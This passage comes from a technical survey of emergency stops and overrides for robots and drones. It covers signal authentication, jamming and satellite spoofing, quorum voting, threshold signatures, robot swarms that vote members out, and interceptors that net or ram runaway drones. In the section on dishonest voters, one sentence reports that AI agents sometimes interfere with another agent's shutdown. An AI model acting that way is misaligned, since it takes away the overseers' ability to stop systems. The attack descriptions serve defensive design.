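The ranges later developed the Enhanced Flight Termination System, which uses encrypted digital messages instead of tones. Authentication makes forgery much harder but introduces a new common-cause failure. If the crew loads the wrong key into both receivers on a rocket, neither will respond. The radio test shortly before launch, which the Range Commanders Council already required for other reasons, can reveal this mistake if it uses the flight key.

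European drones may not get the same protection. CEN's draft standard for ending drone flights, part of its *Aerospace series*, states that IT security "may be useful from an operational point of view" but excludes it. The standard's tests for reliability, independence and descent address faults rather than attacks, so a drone can pass them all with a receiver that accepts a stop command from anyone.

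This omission matters because the European rules require a second way to end the flight. A manufacturer might encrypt the normal control link and then add an independent receiver without authentication, which would give an attacker an easier target. Leaving security out keeps the standard simpler, and compliance is voluntary, but manufacturers will need to find security requirements elsewhere.

### Jamming

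Radio signals weaken roughly with the square of the distance in open space. If an operator is 200 metres from a robot and a jammer of equal power is 20 metres away, the jammer's signal arrives about 100 times as strong. More transmitter power helps only until the attacker brings a stronger jammer or moves closer. A second link on a different band forces the attacker to jam both, and a directional antenna can reduce jamming from other directions.

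*A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of jammer, including constant and reactive ones. A constant jammer is easy to notice if the override link carries regular check messages, because the replies stop. A reactive jammer transmits only when it detects a signal. If the link carries only stop commands, the jammer would transmit nothing until the operator tried to stop the machine. Regular check messages would reveal this jammer too, unless it could tell them from stop commands and block only the stop commands. Encryption isn't needed against forgery, but it can keep the jammer from telling the two apart by making them look like random data, provided they have the same length.

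Once the operator knows about the jamming, the response depends on the machine. A warehouse robot with a permission-to-run override stops when its watchdog timer expires, and an attacker can keep it stopped for as long as the jamming continues. This costs money but injures few people. If a drone cut its motors whenever it lost its override link, anyone with a jammer could crash it. Landing under its own control is safer, but this relies on the flight controller, and the drone has no working override until it is on the ground.

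An attacker can also target the drone's navigation instead of the override link. Civilian satellite navigation signals are unencrypted, and Shrestha and colleagues explain that a drone may accept a slightly stronger false signal as genuine. If an automatic termination system relies on satellite position, a false reading could make it cut the motors well inside the permitted area, or keep them running after the drone has left. The two satellite receivers that EASA accepts as separate sources would both be vulnerable to the same false signal. Comparing the satellite position with motion sensor readings can reveal a sudden jump, but a slow drift is harder to detect.

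### When a separate channel becomes a way in

Data centres have long used separate channels to control computers. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small processor with its own network connection that lets administrators restart the server, switch it off or reinstall its software even when the main processor has hung. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used software package for these controllers. The flaw let an attacker bypass the login and take control of the server, and in June 2025 CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers had exploited.

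Protections on the server's main operating system could not prevent this attack, because the management controller works independently of that system. This independence makes the controller useful in an emergency but also helps the attacker. Administrators can limit the danger by putting management connections on an isolated network, but few robots have an isolated radio link.

Robots have had a similar problem. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack on the Bluetooth service that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on several Unitree robots. According to Libero's *Pericolo o scena organizzata?*, the attack gives full control of a robot and can spread from one robot to another. The affected models include the G1, the type of humanoid that Ding and colleagues stopped over industrial Wi-Fi. Unitree acknowledged the flaws and announced fixes. The set-up service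 was a side channel with more control over the robot than its task required, although it was not an override.

A manufacturer can also build in a stop that nobody else knows about. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes 30 Polish trains that would not run after a competitor of their manufacturer had serviced them, although nothing appeared to be broken. The service company hired hackers, who found instructions in the trains' control computers that immobilised a train under certain conditions, such as after more than ten days at a competitor's workshop. They suspected that the manufacturer had added the instructions to win back maintenance work. No authentication code would have helped, because the command came from the trains' own software. An owner can detect such a stop only by inspecting the software or having someone independent inspect it.

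An override receiver is much safer than a management controller if it can only stop the machine. It doesn't need to change settings, install software or send driving commands, and its owner can replace its keys by cable instead of by radio. An attacker who takes over the receiver can stop the machine needlessly or block a genuine stop command, but can't drive the machine into anybody.

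## Who may trigger the override, and triggering by quorum

An authentication code shows that a stop command came from a transmitter with the right key. Somebody still has to decide who gets the key and what justifies using it. The power to trigger a stop can be given to one operator, to everybody near the machine, to an automatic rule or to a group that votes.

### One operator, everybody nearby or a rule

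A trained operator knows what the machine should be doing and can decide to stop it without consulting anyone. But the stop then depends on one person's attention. The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe, for example, was looking down until about a second before the impact.

If anyone nearby may stop the machine, more people can notice the danger, but they may not act on it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and was caught in the steps. Passengers walked past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then pressed it, and the man died ten days later.

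People do not decide independently whether to press the button. Somebody who sees others walk past may conclude that nothing is wrong, or that a member of staff is already coming. The chance that nobody presses it could therefore be higher than the 12 per cent expected if each of 20 passers-by had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so.

Giving everybody a button also causes false stops. If 5,000 people a day pass a delivery robot and one in 10,000 presses the button for fun, the robot stops needlessly every other day on average. That may be tolerable for a robot on a pavement, but not for a drone that falls when someone presses the button.

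An automatic rule runs continuously and can act within milliseconds, but it responds only to conditions that its designer foresaw and its sensors can measure. The delivery drone that came down on Lake Zurich had such a rule, which stopped the rotors while the drone was still flying stably.

### Arm, then destroy

On American rocket ranges, the safety officer has to send two commands to blow up a rocket. The first, "arm", prepares the firing circuit and on many rockets also shuts down the engines. The explosive charges fire only if "destruct" follows.

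Suppose a stray signal or a slip of the hand produces a false "arm" on one flight in 10,000 and, independently, a false "destruct" equally often. Both then occur on only one flight in 100 million. But both commands have to get through for a real stop, which roughly doubles the chance of a missed one. Requiring a second command also doesn't protect against bad judgement, because an officer who wrongly believes the rocket is off course will send both.

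Many newer rockets carry autonomous termination units. These computers compare the rocket's position and speed with limits loaded before launch, and end the flight themselves if the rocket violates a limit. People still decide when a rocket must be destroyed, but they do so before launch, when they write the limits.

A rocket typically carries two units, and either can end the flight. If each unit misses 1 per cent of real dangers and triggers falsely on 0.1 per cent of healthy flights, the pair misses 0.01 per cent of real dangers but triggers falsely on 0.2 per cent of healthy flights. These figures assume that the units fail independently. If both run the same software with the same limits, an error in the software or the limits will affect both.

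### Whether authority or technique is missing

Perez, a law professor, argues that stopping a system requires a switch, someone with the authority to use it, and rules on what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. To find out what is missing in practice, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents under written rules. Perez settled their disagreements by a set procedure and excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part. Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972 involved no stop. Companies, regulators, courts or service providers made most of the stops in the other 241, and a technical cut-off inside the system accounted for only 32.

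In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an available stop but did not, as on the escalator. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez attributes its absence to missing legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and to missing technology in 126.

For robots, by contrast, technology was missing more often than authority. Where the harm was physical, technology was missing in 51 incidents and authority in 13. Where the system acted autonomously over several steps, technology was missing in 30 and authority in five. Of those 30 incidents, 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. One was a security robot that ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping centre in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. In 2022, a San Francisco police officer used their authority to stop a driverless Cruise taxi but had no control over its motor, and it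 pulled away.

The overall count depends heavily on Perez's coding rule, which assigned deepfakes and similar content to missing authority. The two models agreed in only 60 per cent of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible, and there is no agreement figure for the split between authority and technology. The breakdown by type of harm was exploratory and rests on small numbers. The database also leaves out most stops that worked so well that nobody reported them. Still, the reversal for physical machines is large, and it is plausible because the owner of a runaway robot rarely lacks permission to switch it off.

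Regulators can also order a whole fleet to stop operating. California suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing in 2021, and the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Such orders can't halt a machine that is already out of control. Explicit legal powers of this kind are rare for AI. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

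### European rules for autonomous mobile machines

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) gives the remote stop to a supervisor, a person responsible for overseeing an autonomous mobile machine. It applies from 20 January 2027 to machinery such as warehouse robots. It largely excludes drones and road vehicles, which have their own rules, as well as military and police machines.

Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that gives the supervisor information and warnings. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive, which applies the permission-to-run principle to supervision.

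The machine may accept these remote actions only while the supervisor can see its movements and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for starting the machine, but read literally, it would also block a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when the supervisor may most want one. A designer can avoid this problem by making the machine stop automatically when the picture is lost.

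The European Union requires machines that a driver steers by remote control to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives within a set time (a watchdog function). The machines must also respond only to signals from the intended control units.

These provisions do not require a separate receiver for the supervisor's stop. An autonomous machine's own control system must keep performing its safety functions while a supervisor is giving orders. A manufacturer could therefore use an in-band stop, as long as faults in the control system do not create a hazard.

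The regulation also says that if a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. Anybody at a control position can therefore stop the machine, even though only one person can drive it at a time.

### Requiring two votes out of three

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must agree before the override triggers. Suppose three people or devices watch a machine, and each misses a real danger 1 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the quorum has a large effect:

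| Votes required | Missed stops, when there is a danger | False stops, when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1 in a million | 0.3% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 3 in a million |
| Three of three | 3% | 1 in a billion |

If one vote is required, the stop fails only when all three members miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.01³. If three are required, it fails when any member misses the danger, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99³. If two are required, it fails when at least two members miss the danger. There are three possible pairs, so if each member misses a danger with probability *m*, the group misses it with a probability of about 3*m*². The same formula gives the probability of a false stop if *m* is instead the probability that a member wrongly votes to stop.

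Requiring two votes out of three therefore reduces both errors compared with a single member. Suppose that one check in 1,000 involves a real danger, and that a missed stop is 99 times as harmful as a false one, as in the earlier example. If a false stop counts as one unit of harm, a single member causes an expected harm of 0.0020 per check. Requiring two votes reduces this to 0.00003, about a sixtieth. Requiring only one vote, or all three, is worse than relying on a single member. The expected harm is 0.0030 with one vote because of the false stops, and 0.0029 with all three because of the missed ones.

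A member who can't be reached has the same effect as one who misses the danger. If each member is also out of contact 5 per cent of the time, a group that needs two votes out of three misses 1 per cent of dangers instead of 0.03 per cent, and one that needs all three votes misses 17 per cent. Radio coverage may then matter more than the members' judgement.

### When voters share a sensor

These figures hold only if the members make mistakes independently. Suppose a tenth of each member's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as a dirty lens on a shared camera. With one vote required, missed stops rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. With three required, false stops rise from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10,000.

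When two votes are required, missed stops rise from 0.03 to 0.12 per cent, and false stops rise from 3 in a million to about 1 in 10,000. Requiring a third vote would hardly reduce those false stops, because the faulty camera gives all three members the same wrong information. Three computers running identical software have the same weakness, so a unanimous vote from them may be no more reliable than a single vote.

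The members of a quorum should differ in what they observe and how they judge it. One could watch the machine directly, another its motor current, and a third could be a computer with its own position sensor. People should also vote before they see how the others voted, because somebody who sees two votes for "stop" is likely to add a third without checking the machine.

### Dishonest voters

A dishonest member can vote to stop a healthy machine or refuse to stop a dangerous one. Let *n* be the number of members, *d* the number who may be dishonest and *k* the quorum. *k* must be greater than *d* so that the dishonest members cannot cause a false stop by themselves. It must also be at most *n* − *d* so that the honest members can stop the machine without the dishonest members' votes. Both conditions can hold only if *d* is less than half of *n*.

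Five members with a quorum of three can therefore tolerate two dishonest ones if the honest members never err. The group performs poorly if honest members err as often as in the earlier example. When the two dishonest members refuse to vote, all three honest members have to notice the danger, so the group misses 3 per cent of necessary stops. When the dishonest members vote for a false stop, a mistake by one honest member is enough to trigger it, which happens 0.3 per cent of the time.

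Adding two honest members helps considerably. A group of seven with two dishonest members and a quorum of four misses about 0.1 per cent of dangers, and its false stops fall to about 1 in 100,000.

The voters could be machines, and researchers reported in September 2026 that AI agents sometimes interfere with the shutdown of another agent.

### Agreement without a trusted referee

So far, a trusted receiver on the machine has counted the votes. Without one, the members have to agree on the result among themselves, and a dishonest member can tell some "stop" and others "run".

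Suppose there are three members, A, B and C, and C is dishonest. Any one of them may be silent, so two votes must be enough to decide. If messages between A and B are delayed, A may decide with C, who votes "stop", while B decides with C, who votes "run". A and B then reach opposite decisions, even though both are honest and followed the rules.

A fourth honest member solves the problem. The group now decides with three votes out of four, and any two sets of three have at least two members in common. At least one of those two is honest and won't vote both ways, so the two sets can't reach opposite decisions.

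If up to *d* of the *n* members may be dishonest, the group can wait for only *n* − *d* votes, because the dishonest members may never reply. Two sets of that size have at least *n* − 2*d* members in common. For at least one of these to be honest, *n* − 2*d* must be greater than *d*, so *n* must be greater than 3*d*. More than two thirds of the members therefore have to be honest. The same limit applies when messages arrive on time but are unsigned, because a member can lie about what another member said. If the members sign their messages and every message arrives by a known deadline, fewer honest members are enough.

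A kill switch on one machine rarely needs full agreement among the voting members, because its receiver can count the votes and open the relay when it has enough, whatever the members believe about each other. In a swarm with no central receiver, however, the robots have to agree on which of them they have expelled.

### Splitting the key

A receiver that counts votes has to store every member's public key, check several signatures, and confirm that they come from different members and refer to the same stop. That adds software to a device that should be simple. With a threshold signature, the receiver checks only one signature against one public key. Each member holds a share of the private key, and any *k* members can produce the signature together.

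A designer can use a straight line to split a secret so that it takes two people to recover it. Suppose the secret is 7, the height of the line at position 0, and the line rises by 3 at each step. Three members receive its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. One member alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can have any height at position 0. For a quorum of three, the designer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real schemes use a special arithmetic with very large whole numbers.

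In a threshold signature scheme, each member uses a share of the key to calculate part of a signature on the stop message, and the parts combine into a complete signature. The members don't reassemble the key, since whoever did so could then sign alone. The combined signature is as short as a single signer's, however many members took part. Whoever created and split the key may have kept a copy, so it's safer for the members to generate the shares jointly.

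Splitting the key also protects against an absent key holder. If one person holds the key and is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of stops fail. If any three of five such people can sign, fewer than 1 per cent fail, but if all five have to sign, 41 per cent fail.

In many threshold schemes, the finished signature does not reveal who took part, so an investigator needs other records after a false stop. If each voter signs separately, the signatures identify the voters. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* that a record of who signed can expose dishonest robots, but that the chosen signers can still collude to approve a harmful removal or obstruct a justified one.

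### Fake identities

Because a quorum counts identities, it is vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker registers several fake members to gain extra votes. If five honest members use a fixed quorum of three, an attacker with three fake identities can stop the machine alone.

Requiring a majority of all registered members prevents this, but the attacker can then block the override by registering six members who never vote. A majority of 11 is six, so the five honest members can no longer stop the machine even if they all agree.

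For a warehouse, the obvious defence is a fixed list of voters whom the owner has checked. An open group that strangers may join needs another limit, such as a fee, a cap on new members or a waiting period before they can vote.

### How long a vote takes

With a quorum of *k*, the stop must wait for the *k*th fastest voter. Suppose three spotters had watched the Goodwood drone and needed 1, 2 and 4 seconds to decide. Flying at the agreed limits, the drone would have landed 33 metres further on with one vote required, 44 metres with two and 66 metres with three. The safety buffer was 45 metres wide, so a quorum of two would have left a margin of one metre, not counting the time to transmit the votes.

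For ground robots, designers can match the quorum to the kind of stop. Any one person could pause the robot, but cutting its power or restarting it would take two votes, which the group would cast while the robot is standing still. If the robot doesn't pause within, say, one second, the receiver should accept a single vote to cut the power, because waiting for a second vote is now riskier than letting one person decide.

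### A robot swarm that votes members out

Zakir and colleagues tested voting in a swarm that strangers can join. Small wheeled robots drove around a floor that was 25 per cent white and estimated the white share, and the swarm combined their estimates. Some robots reported false values. "Naive" ones always reported zero, while "smart" ones reported about 9 percentage points less than the swarm's average, to stay just inside the limit used by an earlier detection method.

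The robots recorded their votes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that they maintained themselves. About every eight minutes, each robot checked for suspicious estimates, such as three or more that were nearly identical. A vote began when at least half the robots, and no fewer than five, proposed one. Each voter then submitted a list of suspects. The swarm removed any robot that appeared on at least half the lists and received at least five votes.

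New robots could vote only after contributing a certain number of valid estimates. The researchers compared a waiting period of one estimate with one of ten. They simulated three situations, each starting with 12 robots and lasting an hour, and ran every setting ten times.

In the first experiment, four of the 12 robots were dishonest from the start. Three new robots joined for each one removed, and each newcomer had a 50 per cent chance of being dishonest. With the longer waiting period, the swarm wrongly removed fewer honest robots when the dishonest ones were naive, and caught many more of the dishonest ones when they were smart. When they were smart, about a third of the swarm remained dishonest under either waiting period, but the combined estimate stayed within 5 percentage points of the correct value.

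In the second, harsher experiment, all 12 original robots were honest but every newcomer was dishonest. Two newcomers joined at each of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more joined for every robot removed. With the short waiting period, the newcomers soon voted out honest robots and at times made up the entire swarm. Only the original robots could add entries to the ledger, so removing them could also halt further votes.

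With the longer waiting period, the share of dishonest robots still reached 80 per cent, but it fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no more of them joined. The swarm could recover from a dishonest majority because most of the newcomers had not yet earned a vote. The limit of one half applies to voters, and a waiting period can keep dishonest members from becoming voters until the others have removed them.

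In the third experiment, half the newcomers were dishonest on average, and the swarm was allowed to grow. With the longer waiting period, the swarm almost doubled in size, and the number of smart dishonest robots fell nearly to zero. The vote also removed some honest robots, because their estimates began to resemble those of colluding attackers as they converged.

The team repeated the second experiment with real robots, starting with eight in an arena of one square metre, and ran each of the four combinations of attacker and waiting period once. The swarm's size changed much as it had in the simulations, but a single run per combination gives little evidence of how often the method fails.

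The dishonest robots also sent false estimates from the start. A patient attacker could instead report correct values until it had earned a vote. Zakir and colleagues suggest judging robots on their full history, but the detection method they tested used only recent estimates. All the honest robots used that method, so their votes were not independent.

Voting was also slow, because each vote stayed open for five blocks of the ledger, which took at least 75 seconds. A warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel 150 metres in 75 seconds. That delay is acceptable for expelling a robot that reports bad data, but far too long for an emergency stop.

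### Evicting cars from a radio network

Researchers had studied the same problem years earlier in networks of cars that warn each other about hazards by radio. Each car signs its messages with a certificate, so a central authority can exclude a faulty or malicious car by revoking the certificate. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2009) explains that the authority might publish its list of revoked certificates only about once a day, and other cars would trust the car until the next list came out. The authority could also send a signed "kill" command to the security module in the car, but an attacker who controlled the connection could block it.

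To close this gap, Raya and colleagues proposed LEAVE, a protocol in which neighbouring cars vote. Cars that detect false messages accuse the sender and can exclude it locally before the central authority acts. The vote is fast, but only nearby cars take part, so three attackers surrounding one honest car can outvote it even if nearly every other car in the city is honest.

Clulow and Moore proposed a quorum of one. Any member can evict another at once, but the same message also evicts the accuser, so they called it suicide. In a group of 20 with three dishonest members, those three can evict at most three honest ones, leaving at least 14 honest members. If accusers could stay, a single dishonest member could evict everybody else. The drawback is that an honest member must also evict itself to remove a dishonest one, so it may wait for another member to do it.

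*Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) describes later schemes that combine the two ideas by letting each car vote, evict itself together with the suspect, or abstain. Each choice carries a penalty. The penalty for self-eviction is the largest, so a car would use it mainly when waiting for other votes would be worse.

The delay has remained a problem. *A Transparent Distributed Ledger-based Certificate Revocation Scheme for VANETs* (2020) reports that the standards still had no specific method of revoking vehicles that would keep this period of misplaced trust short. *IPEK* (2026) updates a car's trust score every 50 seconds and revokes the car only after the score has been below a threshold for three rounds in a row. Revocation therefore comes at least 100 seconds after the first low score, and a car on a motorway can travel 3 kilometres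 in that time. Requiring fewer rounds would speed up revocation but exclude more cars whose scores had dipped only briefly.

Eviction from such a network only makes the other cars ignore the evicted car's messages. The car itself keeps driving.

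## Physical intervention by other machines

When a machine keeps moving after every stop command has failed, force is the only way left to stop it. Staff at the World Robot Conference in Beijing tried this in August 2026, when a humanoid robot fell and rolled about on an exhibitor's stand. They failed to calm it, and a visitor filmed the incident, according to РИА Новости's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026), a Russian agency's summary of a report by the Chinese portal Cnwest.

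NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* adds that the robot's remote-control link had reportedly failed before it fell, and that engineers who tried to restrain it struggled to switch it off. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* reports much the same. Both rely on social-media videos and posts, and РИА Новости does not mention a lost link, so that detail remains unconfirmed. A columnist for the Indian newspaper Mint writes that staff had to pin the robot down to switch it off, but gives no source. The accounts agree that the robot thrashed on the floor and that staff could not stop it quickly. None of the four names the maker or says whether the robot had a separate emergency stop.

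If the link did fail, the robot kept running, like any machine that needs a command to stop. Cutting its power would have been unusually safe because the humanoid was already on its back and couldn't fall over. Holding it down was riskier. If a shoulder motor produces 100 newton-metres of torque and the arm is half a metre long, the hand pushes with 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20 kg load.

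Another machine could do this without bringing people within reach of the limbs, but it would have to find the target, catch up with it and overpower it. What that takes depends on the method:

| Method | What the intervening machine must sense | Speed and strength | Where the target ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking or surrounding | Distance, speed and direction of travel | Fast enough to get in front, with at least as much grip | Where the blockers stopped it, perhaps with its motors running |
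| Towing | A place to attach | Slow, but strong enough to drag locked wheels | Wherever the tug takes it |
| Net | Position in three dimensions, and a prediction of the next second or so | Faster than the target, with enough lift for both if the net stays attached | Under the interceptor, or on the ground below |
| Collision | Position to within the target's own width | Faster than the target, or approaching from ahead | Wherever both machines fall |
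| Triggering the target's failsafe | Position, continuously | Fast enough to keep up until the target lands | Wherever its failsafe takes it |

### Blocking and towing on the ground

A wheeled robot can push only as hard as its tyres grip. If the grip is 0.6 times the weight on the wheels, a 100 kg robot that drives all its wheels pushes with at most about 590 newtons. A machine that blocks it with the same tyres and locked brakes has to weigh at least 100 kg, or the robot will push it along.

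The blocker also has to get in front of the runaway. If it starts 20 metres behind a runaway moving at 2 metres per second and drives at 3 metres per second, it draws level after 20 seconds, when the runaway has covered 40 metres. A fleet can avoid most of this delay by using a robot that is already ahead. Keeping that robot moving makes the impact gentler than parking it in the way. If it drives at 1.8 metres per second, the runaway catches up and hits it with a hundredth of the energy of a collision with a parked robot. The blocker can then brake with the runaway against its bumper.

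A runaway robot that can turn or reverse may get around a single blocker. Three round robots can pen in a round runaway of the same size by touching it at equally spaced points around its edge. The gaps between them are then about 1.5 times a robot's radius, too narrow for the runaway, which is two radii wide. If it pushes into the middle of a gap, it presses on the robots on both sides, and each must withstand as much force as if the runaway pushed straight at it.

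The force may also grow, because the runaway's speed controller can wind up while the machine is blocked. In the earlier example, the controller would reach full throttle within six seconds. The blockers then have to hold back a machine running at full power until its battery runs down or somebody reaches between them to switch it off.

Towing is more useful for a robot that has already stopped in a bad place, such as a junction where it blocks every robot behind it. Spring-closed brakes, which make a power cut safe, also make the robot hard to move. Dragging a 100 kg robot with locked wheels takes about 590 newtons, compared with about 20 if the wheels turn freely. A lever that releases the brakes by hand would let a much smaller tug tow the robot, but on a slope the tug must be attached before anyone pulls the lever.

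### Surrounding a drone or triggering its failsafe

Papaioannou, Kolios and Ellinas (2023), in *Distributed Estimation and Control for Jamming an Aerial Target with Multiple Agents*, describe earlier designs in which a group of drones forms a ring around an intruder to keep it out of a restricted zone or escort it away. Many of these designs assume that a separate system supplies the intruder's exact position. A ring of drones can't hold a target as ground robots can, so it works only if the target's software or pilot steers away from them. The Goodwood drone, which was levelling itself with its throttle frozen, would have kept climbing even if other drones had surrounded it.

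Papaioannou and colleagues instead propose using the group to follow the target and jam its satellite navigation. Many consumer drones land automatically when they lose this signal, so the pursuers would keep jamming until the target lands. Each pursuer carries a radar that measures the target's distance and direction with some error. The pursuers combine their estimates, predict the target's path and plan their movements to stay close to it without jamming one another. Because they follow the target, they can use weaker signals than a jammer on the ground, and buildings are less likely to block those signals.

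The team tested the coordinated pursuit in simulation, but had earlier confirmed with real equipment that the loss of navigation could trigger an automatic landing. The method depends on the target having a working failsafe of this kind. The Goodwood drone didn't use satellite navigation, so disturbing that signal would have done nothing. Because the failsafe runs on the flight controller, the method is also likely to fail when the controller has caused the runaway. It may work better on a working drone with a hostile pilot than on a broken one. The interference can also affect other nearby aircraft that navigate by satellite.

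### Catching a drone with a net

An interceptor can fire a net or carry one hanging beneath it. A fired net reaches further, but each launcher has only a few shots. The research platform described in *MRS Drone* (2023) began with a launcher, a precise satellite receiver and a camera for finding a marker on the target. After tests, its developers changed to a hanging net and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in three dimensions. The final prototype had eight propellers so it could carry the equipment and still manoeuvre hard.

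*Towards Safe Mid-Air Drone Interception* (Pliska, Vrba and colleagues, 2024) describes how such an interceptor finds and follows its target. The lidar builds a map of the surroundings, and software searches it for flying objects. The calculated position can be wrong because the lidar's range measurement has a small error, the lidar sees only the near side of the target, and the interceptor doesn't know its own position and tilt exactly. An error of one degree in the interceptor's tilt moves the estimated position by 87 centimetres when the target is 50 metres away, and by 17 centimetres when it is 10 metres away.

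The interceptor also has to predict where the target will be. Pliska and colleagues run two predictions at once, one assuming constant velocity and one assuming constant acceleration, and give more weight to whichever fits the latest measurements better. Predictions quickly become inaccurate if the target's motion changes. If the target unexpectedly accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, a prediction that doesn't include this acceleration is off by about 0.4 metres after half a second and 1.5 metres after one second.

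The interceptor steers using a variant of proportional navigation. If the direction to a moving object stays constant while its distance shrinks, the two will meet, so the interceptor turns to keep that direction constant. The basic rule works only while the interceptor is getting closer, so it fails when the target has just flown past. In simulations on 100 flight paths, totaling almost 14 hours of flight, the team's variant made contact fastest and caught the target most often of the methods compared.

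Success rates from real flights are scarce. At MBZIRC 2020, an international robotics contest with 215 registered teams and 22 finalists, only four teams intercepted the target drone, according to Pliska and colleagues, even though the organisers had told the teams in advance what it would look like and how it would fly. The success rate per attempt may have been lower than four in 22, because that figure counts teams rather than attempts.

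In later flights, Pliska and colleagues caught a manoeuvring target flying at 5 metres per second, in one case in about two seconds. This was a clear advance on earlier work with fired nets, which had caught only hovering drones. But the Goodwood drone passed along the runway at up to 25 metres per second before it ran away. Several flights are also too few to show much about reliability. Even ten catches in ten attempts would rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

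*Vision-Based Cooperative MAV-Capturing-MAV* (2025) describes a group of pursuing drones, each with a camera, a computer and a net gun. Each pursuer uses a simplified model of the net's flight to calculate quickly when the target is within reach. The group caught a moving, uncooperative target in real flights. Using several pursuers also helps make up for the limited number of shots. If each shot has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, three shots have an 87.5 per cent chance of catching the target.

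After the catch, the interceptor can carry the target away only if it has enough thrust to lift both and still steer. An 8 kg interceptor that can lift 16 kg, including its own weight, could hold up an 8 kg target but would have no thrust left for steering. With a 4 kg target, it would have a quarter of its thrust in reserve. If the interceptor lets go, or if it fires a net with no line attached, the target falls with its propellers tangled, much as it would after a power cut.

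Stopping a real runaway with another aircraft would be hard, as the Goodwood incident shows. The drone there climbed at about 10 metres per second. An interceptor that took off 30 seconds later and climbed at 15 metres per second would have reached it after about a minute, at a height of roughly 900 metres. It would then have had to hold up the 95 kg drone or let it fall from that height.

A company can stop its own drones more easily than strangers' drones. It can paint markers on its own, fit them with separate position transmitters and keep an interceptor strong enough for the heaviest. The early prototype in *MRS Drone* relied on such a marker, which a stranger's drone wouldn't carry.

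### Ramming

An interceptor can also stop a drone by flying into it. Ramming needs no net or spare lift, but it requires more accurate aim. It usually sends two damaged aircraft to the ground instead of one, so it does more harm than a relay that cuts motor power over the same spot. *Vision-Based Cooperative MAV-Capturing-MAV* also notes the danger to the public and to the interceptor itself.

An interceptor that approaches a runaway drone from behind has more time to correct its aim or break off than one that approaches head-on, but the chase takes longer and may end over people. If the drone flies at 15 metres per second and the interceptor at 20, they close at 35 metres per second head-on but at only 5 from behind. With ten measurements a second, the distance changes by 3.5 metres from one measurement to the next in a head-on approach, and by half a metre in an approach from behind. Ramming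 is hard to justify except over empty ground or water, and only when the drone is heading somewhere a crash would do more harm.

### Robots that detect and isolate a faulty neighbour

Before robots can intervene, the fault has to be detected. *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2009) describes a way for robots to detect faults in their neighbours. Each robot flashes its lights and adjusts its rhythm to the flashes it sees, as some fireflies do, until the group flashes together. A robot that has failed completely stops flashing, and its neighbours treat it as faulty. The researchers tested the method on real robots and in simulation, but the repairs that followed detection were simulated.

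The flashes work like the run messages in a permission-to-run design, except that neighbouring robots watch for them, rather than a receiver on the machine. The method therefore needs no radio or central computer. But a robot that has failed completely is usually the least dangerous kind of faulty robot, because it stands still. If the navigation program goes wrong while the light-control program keeps running, the robot flashes on time and its neighbours see nothing unusual. To catch this fault, they have to watch how the robot moves, which makes false alarms more likely.

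Partial failures can be worse for a swarm than complete ones. In a group of robots that travel together towards a beacon, a robot whose motors have failed but whose signals still work can hold the others back, because they try to stay near it. Timmis and colleagues based a remedy on the immune system, in which cells can wall off an infection by forming a ball around it called a granuloma. In their method, which they tested in simulation, some of the healthy robots gather around the failing one and share energy with it while the rest of the swarm carries on.

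In the granuloma method, robots physically surround the faulty one, whereas the blockchain vote described earlier only excluded dishonest robots from the group's calculations. But the method suits a robot that is short of energy and barely moving. Robots that surround a runaway robot need the grip and weight calculated above, and a simulation of energy sharing doesn't test whether they have enough of either.

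### Stopping the wrong machine

Guardians, the robots that watch for runaways and attack them, will sometimes attack a healthy robot by mistake. Suppose a warehouse has 500 robots that each work 16 hours a day. The guardians wrongly classify a healthy robot as out of control once in 10,000 robot-hours, and a real runaway occurs once in a million robot-hours. The guardians would then attack four healthy robots every five days and one real runaway about every four months, or 100 healthy robots for each runaway.

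Much of this problem disappears if the guardians don't make the judgement. An operator or a quorum first triggers the ordinary override, and the guardians may move only if the robot fails to stop. If people trigger the override ten times a day and it fails once in 1,000 uses, the guardians act about once every 100 days.

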